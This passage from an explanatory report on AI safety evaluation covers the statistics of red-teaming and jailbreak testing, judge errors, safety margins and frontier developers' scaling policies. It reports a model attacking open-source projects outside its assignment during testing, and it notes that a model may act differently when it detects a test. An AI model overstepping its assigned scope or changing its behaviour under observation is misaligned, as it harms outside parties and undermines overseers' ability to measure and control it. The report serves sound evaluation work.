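| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but no practical amount would have protected it from attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

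Both adversaries were so weak at Go that they lost to human amateurs. They could beat KataGo, which could beat any professional, only because they had learned its particular weaknesses. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, but a person could learn its strategy by studying its games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, did this and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help. The expert won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

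### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 this seemed to have worked, as the adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, with about half as much computing as before. Using a slightly different form of the attack, it won 47% of games against the new version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% when it searched 100,000.

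*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained adversaries could still beat versions of KataGo that had received over twice as much of this special training. One won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, at 512 positions per move. It repeatedly got KataGo to give away two stones, without using the ring. This attack works less well than the ring when KataGo searches deeply, but a human expert can copy it too.

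Other researchers have tried changing the network's design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests the ring adversary against a network that includes a transformer, a component meant to help the network take in the whole board. But an adversary trained against KataGo may fail against any unfamiliar design, so a fair test would also train a new adversary against the new network.

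Software repair has a similar problem. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* points out that a repair may stop the original exploit but fail against a later attack. Both kinds of defence therefore need to be tested against adaptive attackers.

### When a failure refutes a claim

KataGo's record shows that a high average score against the usual opponents is weak evidence of how a program will do in the worst case. An average weights each situation by how often it comes up. If a program always loses to one strategy, but opponents use that strategy in only 1 game in 10,000, the losses lower its win rate by 0.01 percentage points. An opponent who knows about the weakness can use the strategy in every game.

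Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to beat, so the weakness they found gives some reason to suspect similar problems in other systems. But they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Other strong systems may not have a weakness this bad, so each one needs its own test.

Whether such a failure refutes a claim depends on the conditions the claim states. "KataGo beats top professionals in ordinary play" is still true, provided the professionals don't use the ring attack. "No human can beat KataGo" is false, because a human expert has beaten it repeatedly under normal playing conditions.

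Suppose a model detects 99% of malicious code in a test, and a tester finds one disguise that always fools it. This barely narrows a claim that the model catches accidental mistakes by honest programmers, because they don't disguise their mistakes. But it refutes a claim that the model protects a company against attackers, if attackers could find the disguise and reuse it.

A blind spot is much less reassuring when the claim is that a model is dangerous. A trick might make a hacking model waste its time on a worthless machine, but the model would still threaten every company that hadn't set up the trick, and the model's developers could train the weakness away. To show that such a model is less dangerous than its score suggests, a tester has to show that it fails against the defences companies actually have.

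## Calculating what the results support

The tester now has counts, such as 0 successes in 1,000 attacks or 12 in 12 runs, and some confidence that each success was genuine. The next step is to calculate which long-run success rates are compatible with those counts. The calculation is short, but it depends on how the tester chose the trials and who judged them, and a mistake about either can distort the result much more than chance can.

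### Bounds from all failures and all successes

Suppose that a share p of the attacks in some large pool would work, and a tester draws n of them at random. The chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, an unbroken run of failures would be very unlikely, so the tester can rule out large values. By convention, a 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

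> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5 was a universal jailbreak, and the same was true for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of attacks drawn in the same way would be universal jailbreaks for each model. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If each combination were equally likely to be drawn, a rate of 0.3% would mean at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The result therefore limits how often an attacker picking at random would find a universal jailbreak, but many could still exist.

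The bound doesn't cover attacks from outside the pool. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and it is one of the repeated-query methods that FAR.AI left out. FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety". The 500 expert attacks also produced no universal jailbreak for either model, and the formula would give a limit of 0.6%. But the expert picked those attacks by hand, so it isn't clear what larger group of attacks the 0.6% would describe.

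The same reasoning works in reverse for a perfect score. If a model succeeds in all n runs, the lower limit on its success rate is the value of p at which p^n = 0.05. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on the Zero Energy range therefore support a long-run rate of at least 78%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the limit is 76%. Because the sample is so small, counting its one interrupted run as a failure would lower the limit to 66%.

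These limits are for repeated runs on one network. If the claim is about hardened networks in general, the sample size is one no matter how many runs are done on Zero Energy, so the formula gives a lower limit of 5%.

### Comparing two small samples

The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts. It is tempting to say that the newer one is twice as good. To see how weak the evidence is, imagine writing the 20 results on cards, nine marked "success" and eleven marked "failure", then shuffling them and dealing ten to each checkpoint. The split would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and its result is usually written p = 0.37. (If the total number of successes can vary, the chance of a gap of three or more is about a quarter. It is higher here because nine successes can only split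 into gaps of one, three, five and so on.)

A p-value of 0.37 is not evidence that the checkpoints are equally good, either, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from the newer one being about 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Two systems with equal scores can also have different true success rates. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. That score is compatible with any success rate from about 11% to 60%.

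### How far a clean test should change a belief

A bound shows which rates are compatible with a result. Developers often have a narrower question, such as whether new safety training has halved the rate of harmful outputs. Kaur analyses how much a test with no harmful outputs helps answer that question.

The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under two hypotheses. Let p1 be the harm rate if the model is unsafe and p0 the rate if it is acceptably safe. An unsafe model gives no harmful output on one prompt with probability 1 − p1, and on n independent prompts with probability (1 − p1)^n. Dividing by the same expression for the safe model gives:

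> likelihood ratio = [(1 − p1) ÷ (1 − p0)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely whether the model is safe or unsafe, and so is not evidence for either. The closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger a clean test is as evidence that the model is safe. To update, the tester multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. Kaur expresses the evidence in bits, each of which halves those odds.

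The table shows this calculation for 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark. The last column applies to someone who initially thought the two hypotheses were equally likely.

| Harm rates compared | Likelihood ratio | Evidence from a clean test | Remaining chance that the rate was not halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | 3.8 bits | 7% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.4 bits | 44% |
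| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 | 0.04 bits | 49% |

A model with a harm rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing none is strong evidence that the rate is lower. Models with rates of 0.01% and 0.005% would both almost certainly produce none, so the result can't distinguish between them.

By the same arithmetic, a test with one harmful output can still favour the lower of two possible rates. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, it favours 0.5% by a factor of nearly seven, because a model with the 1% rate would probably have produced more harmful outputs. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful output favours the higher rate. This reasoning applies only to questions about rates. If the question is whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one success that others can reproduce is far stronger evidence than any number of prompts that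 produce no harmful output.

### Why larger prompt sets don't solve the problem

Each tenfold drop in the harm rate requires about ten times as many prompts. By Kaur's calculation, a clean test that cuts the odds tenfold needs 458 prompts for a rate of 1%, about 46,000 for 0.01%, and about 460,000 for 0.001%. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical ceiling, at which a clean test cannot even halve the odds if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The ceiling is an assumption about budgets, and an evaluator with more money could test somewhat lower rates.

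The prompts also have to be independent, which may be harder than paying for the answers. Benchmark designers often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

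Sampling several answers to each prompt creates a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Those figures support an estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts are risky. Readers can't use them to calculate what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

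A better way to learn about rare harms is to use a test whose results differ more between safe and unsafe models. Suppose that a red-team campaign elicits the harm from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.2 bits of evidence from a single trial. A fixed prompt set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about whether a harm rate of 0.1% has been halved. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of the safe models, five failed campaigns in a row provide only 2.9 bits. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a high attack success rate doesn't make a test good, since the rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases.

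An evaluator can estimate the first of these two rates by running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that developers often have such models but almost never report the result. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires a model everyone agrees is acceptably safe. An evaluator who can only say that the second rate is at most 30% should use 30%, which understates the evidence. If the target model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, the rate measured on the unsafe model will be too high, and a failed campaign will be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

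An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign. Counting the messages as a hundred independent trials would exaggerate the evidence, raising it from 3.2 bits to more than 300. An independent repeat requires a different tester who starts again without having seen the first attempt.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Likelihood ratios and confidence intervals both assume that the counts measure what they are supposed to measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates would fail even without sampling error. They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each rate must validly measure its quantity. They liken breaking the first condition to running a medical trial that compares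 two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The new drug could look better just because its patients had less time to die, and a larger trial wouldn't fix that.

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported that their new attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established attack. The new method collected 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established method collected one. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%, so the extra tries could account for much of the gap.

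Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Junjie Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each method about 50 tries. On this model, the best jailbreak had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate attacks add little to repeating a plain request. A fair test of a new attack would give plain repetition the same number of tries.

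The average success rate for single tries isn't enough to calculate the success rate over many tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings that control how a model picks its words, the average single-try rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose a great deal. At the more random settings, many requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success on each try, which made at least one success in 49 tries likely. The evaluator therefore needs results for each request, because the average doesn't show this change.

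Differences between prompt sets can also make a comparison meaningless. Chu's team intended their 160 requests to violate companies' usage policies, and found success rates above 80% for political activities on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues judged one of the ten political requests a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. Another category included a request to explain how subscriptions to adult websites work. A model that answers such a question is behaving acceptably, so a high success rate on prompts like these is poor evidence that it is unsafe.

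Comparisons between subjects have the same problem. If a model helps with 60% of the harmful requests in one subject and 20% in another, its safeguards may be weaker in the first, or the requests there may be milder. The comparison is more useful if both sets of requests are sampled from what people really ask. The rates then show which kind of harmful help the model gives more readily in practice, even if they don't show which safeguards are stronger.

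### Judges whose errors differ between models

Even with identical prompts and numbers of tries, two models can get different scores because the judge makes different mistakes about them. The measured success rate is the sum of two parts:

> (true rate × share of successes caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly counted)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed equally often against two models and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The full figures are:

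| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successes that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks 14 points less safe, though the models are equally safe. With thousands of attacks, the confidence intervals would be narrow and the difference would seem certain. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either.

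An evaluator who knows both of the judge's error rates for each model can correct the bias. The evaluator subtracts the share of failures the judge counts as successes from the measured success rate, then divides the result by the difference between that share and the share of real successes the judge counts. For model B, this gives (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 50%. To find the error rates, people have to check a sample of answers from each model and each kind of attack. Without those rates, changing the judge can reverse a ranking. In one jailbreak study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

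Errors of this size seem to be common in tests of jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit in which people agreed with an automated judge on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 answers it had marked as harmful. On a balanced sample of the same answers, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. They would be more accurate on an ordinary mix of answers, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals from this one. But the answers that remain are the ones that determine a reported success rate.

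Attacks that collect many answers are especially likely to benefit from a judge's mistakes. One attack in the audit sampled up to 10,000 answers per request. If all 10,000 were failures, a judge that wrongly accepts 1 failure in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of recording at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several positive verdicts for each request before trusting the result.

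Judges can also miss real successes, which makes safeguards look stronger than they are. FAR.AI's judge missed about a third of the successful biology attacks in the sample that people checked. If it missed the same share for every jailbreak, one that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist. Timm and colleagues report that the judge's errors do not affect the comparison between models. This is plausible because the gaps between models are large, but the absolute counts are probably too low.

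An evaluator can find some faults in a judge without human labels by counting how often the judge uses each class. This can expose a fault reported in *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), which found that small language models tend to label compliance as evasion when asked to sort answers into four classes without training for the task. If a judge never uses the class for full compliance, even on answers from a model without safeguards, the evaluator should replace the judge.

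### Uncertainty about the conditions

A confidence interval covers only the chance variation between repeats of a test under the same conditions. Changing a condition often changes the result by much more. FAR.AI's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are one example, and AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model sometimes attacked software projects outside its assignment, are another. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, gives the counts of these attacks with and without an explicit ban on internet access.

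| What the test counted | Setting | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Random attacks | 18 of 1,000 | 1.8% | 1.1% to 2.8% |
| Universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Expert attacks | 231 of 500 | 46.2% | 41.9% to 50.6% |
| Out-of-scope attacks by GPT-6 Astra | Instructions silent on internet access | 60 of 499 | 12.0% | 9.5% to 15.2% |
| Out-of-scope attacks by GPT-6 Astra | Internet access forbidden | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.4% |

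The interval for the random attacks on Gemini is less than 2 points wide, but the expert's rate is 44 points higher. Although the interval is correct for random attacks, 2.8% is far too low as an estimate of the worst case. Pooling the settings is even more misleading. The two sets of Astra runs together give a rate of 6.2%, with an interval from 4.9% to 7.9%, which doesn't describe the results under either set of instructions.

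Repeating a test at one setting cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of setting. AISI found that raising the cap on compute changes both a model's measured capability and how fast AI appears to be advancing. Extra runs at the lower cap would not have shown this. An evaluator who can do 1,000 runs could use them all at one setting and estimate a rate near 50% to within about 3 percentage points. With 250 runs at each of four settings, each estimate would be accurate to within about 6 points, and the evaluator would also see how much the settings matter. The second plan is usually better for a safety claim, unless the result is so close to the threshold that 3 points could change the conclusion.

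Stopping early where the results are already clear can free up runs for more settings. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool, optstop, that automatically ends sampling when the interval around an estimate is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. In nine trials, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports that scores with and without early stopping differed by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most.

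The tool stops according to the width of the interval, so it avoids the bias of a tester who stops as soon as the score looks good. The tasks have to be in random order, because if the easy ones come first, the tool may stop before reaching the hard ones. Its intervals can also be too narrow, particularly when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. In one set of simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Fixing the number of trials in advance and using the rule of three is safer for a claim that attacks never succeed.

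A report should give an interval at each setting, followed by the range across settings. For Gemini, the report might read: "Universal jailbreaks made up 1.8% of random attacks (95% interval 1.1% to 2.8%) and 46% of expert attacks (42% to 51%). We did not test attackers who adapt to the model's replies." The range from 1.8% to 46% is not a confidence interval, because the settings were not a random sample, and an untested setting could fall outside it. If the concern is expert attackers, the claim should use the expert figure, because averaging the two would understate the risk.

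When an evaluator tests many settings, the highest score will tend to be too high. Suppose that an evaluator tries ten prompts with 20 runs each, and the model's true success rate is 30% with each prompt. The best prompt will score around 46% on average, by luck. The evaluator can correct for this by running the best prompt again and reporting only the new runs.

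## Deciding how large a safety margin must be and when it runs out

A developer may have sound evidence that its model is below a danger threshold and still have too small a safety margin. The model may improve after the test, the testers may have underestimated its capabilities, and safeguards that held during testing may fail later. The developer has to decide how large a margin would cover these possibilities, and for how long.

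### A required margin with no required size

The EU's voluntary code requires its signatories to keep a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), the margin has to allow for three sources of error:

- changes in the risk itself, such as capability gains after the assessment;
- faults in the assessment, such as weak elicitation;
- safeguards that people get around, switch off or subvert.

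The margin must also be "appropriate" for the risk, but the measure specifies no size, unit or formula. A single number would be hard to set, because a margin that makes sense for time horizons can't be applied to a biology quiz. Without a required number, the developer chooses the size, and a small margin is usually better for its business.

Signatories may also have to consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. AISI, for example, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range, but two did. An evaluator that has underestimated progress like this should allow for faster progress in its next assessment.

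### Turning distance into time

In an invented example, a developer measures its model's cyber time horizon as 1 hour at a 50% success rate, and its danger threshold is 8 hours. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) uses 8 hours for a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, though METR wrote it as a template and doesn't present its tiers as adequate.

Going from 1 hour to 8 takes three doublings. At AISI's earlier estimate of 8 months per doubling, the margin would last 24 months, and at its later estimate of 4.7 months, it would last 14. (AISI's estimates are for horizons at an 80% success rate, so this assumes that horizons at 50% grow equally fast.)

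Suppose weak elicitation made the model's horizon look half as long as it was, so the true horizon was 2 hours. Only two doublings would remain, which would take about 9 months at the faster rate. A factor of two is a fairly mild error. When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, one model's horizon rose sixfold. An error of that size would leave the developer about two months.

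The developer can't use all of the remaining time either. If new safeguards take five months to build and test, the developer has to start within four months to have them ready by month nine.

These doubling times describe progress from one leading model to the next, so they predict when the developer's newer models will cross the threshold, not when the tested model will. A model that nobody retrains improves only as people find better prompts, build better scaffolds or spend more on computing, so its margin will probably last longer.

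### Adding up the errors

Suppose the developer runs a full test every six months and updates the model in between. It needs to know whether three doublings will cover everything that could go wrong before the next test. The table expresses each error in doublings. The growth figures use doubling times of 4.7 months and 2.9 months; AISI's results at large token budgets imply the faster rate. The other figures are invented.

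| Source of error | Best estimate | Bad case (1 chance in 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over six months | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Ability hidden by weak elicitation | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Chance error in the measurement | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.6 | 3.8 |

The simplest method is to add the bad cases for the three errors. They total 3.8 doublings, so a margin of three doublings is too small. But this assumes that all three happen at once, and if the errors are independent, the chance of all three being at least that bad is 1 in 8,000.

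Alternatively, the developer can combine the errors as probability distributions. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the developer squares the amounts by which each bad case exceeds its best estimate (0.8, 0.7 and 0.7), adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives 1.3. Adding this to the best estimates gives 2.9 doublings, so the margin of three is just large enough. With that margin, there is about a 3.5% chance that the model crosses the threshold before the next test.

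That conclusion is fragile because the errors may share a cause. When researchers are rapidly inventing better scaffolds, testers are more likely to have missed a good one, and capabilities are also likely to grow faster. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the required margin rises to 3.1 doublings, which is more than the developer has. Elicitation errors can also be far larger than a bell curve would suggest, as Project Naptime showed with GPT-4 Turbo.

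Combining distributions is reasonable when the evaluator can estimate them from a record of past errors. Without such a record, adding the bad cases is safer, and the developer can report both totals to show how much the total depends on the method.

The table leaves out safeguard failures because the claim in the example is that the model lacks the ability, whatever its safeguards do. A developer that relies on safeguards needs a separate margin for them, perhaps measured in money. If a jailbreak costs $16,000 to find and the attacker in the threat model has $1,000, the margin disappears once the cost has halved four times. However, this kind of margin rarely shrinks steadily, because one published jailbreak can remove it overnight and a fix can restore it the next day.

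### When growth is not steady

All the dates above assume a constant doubling time. AISI revised its own estimate of that time from 8 months to 4.7 months, which would have shortened the example's margin by ten months even if the model had not changed.

Progress also comes in steps. A developer's best model may stay the same for five months, then gain two doublings the day a new one replaces it. A developer can therefore cross the threshold months earlier than forecast, even if the forecast's average rate is right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models.

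AI systems that do AI research could speed up the trend. Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of progress caused by such automation as one sign of a dangerous threshold. If the rate doubled at the start, the example's 9 months would shrink to less than 5. Growth could also slow, for instance because of a shortage of computing power. The developer would then have prepared too early, which is usually the less harmful mistake.

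A range therefore conveys the uncertainty better than a single date. Signatories of the EU code must estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may give a range or a probability distribution. With two doublings left, the developer in the example might write "between 5 and 16 months", where 16 months assumes that the doubling time returns to 8 months.

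### How developers have set buffers

In the first version of its scaling policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing that would have been needed to train an equally good model without improvements in training methods. It designed its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, and repeated them after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months.

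The fourfold interval between tests had to be smaller than the sixfold buffer because a model that narrowly avoided the alarm at one test could be up to four times further along by the next. The remaining factor of 1.5 allowed training to continue while the tests ran. If a model turned out to have passed the danger level anyway, Anthropic planned to lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them.

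This rule is flawed because a sixfold increase in compute doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in any particular skill. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, explaining in the policy's changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needs. It replaced the rule with informal estimates of how further progress would affect results. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve their methods.

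The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and sets no fixed buffer. Instead, Anthropic publishes an argument about the overall risk every three to six months, with extra analyses when a new model is significantly more capable. The argument can include evidence that a single number would leave out, but without a fixed buffer it is harder for an outsider to say that the company has broken its rule.

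Google sets alert thresholds below the levels it considers critical. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), reaching an alert threshold should signal that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google doesn't publish the size of this "safety buffer" between the two levels. If progress is too fast for the buffer, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. It may also update the threshold if a model reaches it but still seems far from the critical level.

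That last option is sensible when the first alert threshold was too cautious, but a company under pressure could keep raising the threshold as its models improve. This is already a practical question, because Gemini 3.1 Pro has reached the cyber alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. In its review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk welcomes the lower capability levels that Google added in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks, but objects that the company still relies on its internal judgement with little outside accountability.

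OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. High therefore works as an early warning for Critical, but OpenAI describes the levels in words and doesn't specify how far apart they are. The April 2025 version appears to be current, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the basis of its approach.

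In cybersecurity, that distance gave OpenAI about six months. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and by 7 August it could no longer rule out that its next major model was Critical. A developer that needed a year to build the stronger safeguards would not have finished in time, even if it had started on the day of the High rating.

One outside proposal, *Responsible Scaling* from the policy research group IAPS, did include a number. It tentatively suggests setting one danger level at a hundredth of the estimated risk of the next, before counting any safeguards. Measuring the gap in terms of risk makes different dangers comparable, but it requires estimating very small probabilities that nobody can check against experience.

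### From missing abilities to safeguards

While a model is clearly below a threshold, its developer can argue that it couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried to use it that way. Once the model gets too close to the threshold, the developer has to argue that safeguards will keep such attempts from succeeding.

OpenAI prepared for this change in April 2025 by adding reports on safeguards to its existing reports on capabilities, so that its leaders would weigh both before a release. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the revised policy, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable protections, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar.

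The capability margin in cybersecurity ran out in the late summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, having judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

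OpenAI tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, without waiting for proof. This approach applies a safety margin without choosing a number, because the developer acts when the top of its uncertainty range reaches the threshold. A developer that underestimates its uncertainty will therefore act late.

The release increased the harm a jailbreak could do. Someone who defeats a model's safeguards gains little if the model lacks a dangerous ability, but anyone who fully defeats Astra's safeguards gets a model that its own developer rates as Critical. The safeguards now have to provide the safety margin that used to come from the model lacking that ability.

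Anthropic reached a similar point in biology, with less certainty. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that the company's tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, which made the threshold hard to use as a clear line. Some observers fear that without clear thresholds, risk could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Developers can still hold a model back when they doubt their safeguards. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace.

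### From a score to a risk

So far, the margin has been a distance between scores, but a model can pass a threshold and add little danger if people could already do the same thing with a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should measure harmful capability uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what ordinary tools allow.

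They recommend comparing three conditions on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Some people work with ordinary tools, others also have the model, and the model attempts the task alone. The last condition shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's work. The main measure is a ratio:

> uplift = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

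If 5% of people succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, the uplift is the ratio of the two rates, 5. This ratio depends on which ordinary tools the comparison group can use. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. A developer that let the comparison group use last year's models would get a smaller ratio and could miss the same slow drift that affects comparisons between open-weight releases.

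The ratio by itself can also mislead. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is an uplift of 5 and a rise from 20% to 60% is an uplift of 3, yet the second produces 100 times as many additional successes among the same number of people. An evaluator should also report the difference between the two rates and estimate how many people might try. An extra 0.4 percentage points means 400 more successes among 100,000 people but probably none among ten.

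When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability and needs the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, having no successes may be luck. If none of 20 unaided people succeed, their true success rate could be as high as 14%, so three successes among 20 people with the model (15%) would be weak evidence of any uplift.

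Vaccaro and colleagues say most trials of this kind have been too small. They want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift, such as a fivefold one, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. By a standard approximation, detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would take about 76 people in each group, and detecting a rise from 1% to 5% would take about 470. The biology trial with 153 participants was just large enough to detect the first rise, if the participants were split evenly.

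When a developer wants to support a safety claim with a trial that found no significant effect, Vaccaro and colleagues ask for an equivalence test, which checks whether all plausible values of the effect fall within limits the evaluator set in advance.

Large trials take months, and a developer may release several models in that time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then forecasting each new model's uplift from its scores. The evaluator would run new trials as spot checks and whenever a forecast passed a preset limit. This could save a lot of time for small updates. Forecasting is riskier for a model that scores well above any in the earlier trials, which is also the model people most need to know about, because the estimated relationship may not hold at higher scores.

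### What a wrong margin costs

If the margin is too small, a developer may release a dangerous model without the protections it needs. Some of the resulting harm may be impossible to undo, especially if the developer has published the weights.

A margin that is too large also causes problems. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense. Defenders then lose time while attackers may be using other models. Staff can also learn to ignore alarms after repeated false ones.

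The two kinds of cost help determine how much risk of a crossing to accept. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million, and that releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $10 billion of harm on average. If the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds:

> $50 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.5%

In the worked example, a margin of three doublings left a 3.5% chance of crossing the threshold before the next test. That is seven times the 0.5% acceptable at these costs, though it meets the usual 1-in-20 standard. Reaching 0.5% would take a margin of 3.6 doublings, close to the 3.8 from adding the bad cases.

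Less burdensome precautions justify a larger margin than more burdensome ones. A developer might increase monitoring when a model is four doublings from the threshold, restrict some users at three, and delay a release at two. A developer that instead takes one large step at the threshold has to choose between acting much too early and acting too late.

Anthropic also warns that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This may be true, but any developer can use the argument to justify a smaller margin, so it needs evidence about what rivals are doing. When comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and the separate trust that helps oversee the company, as well as from its executives.

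### What should trigger a retest

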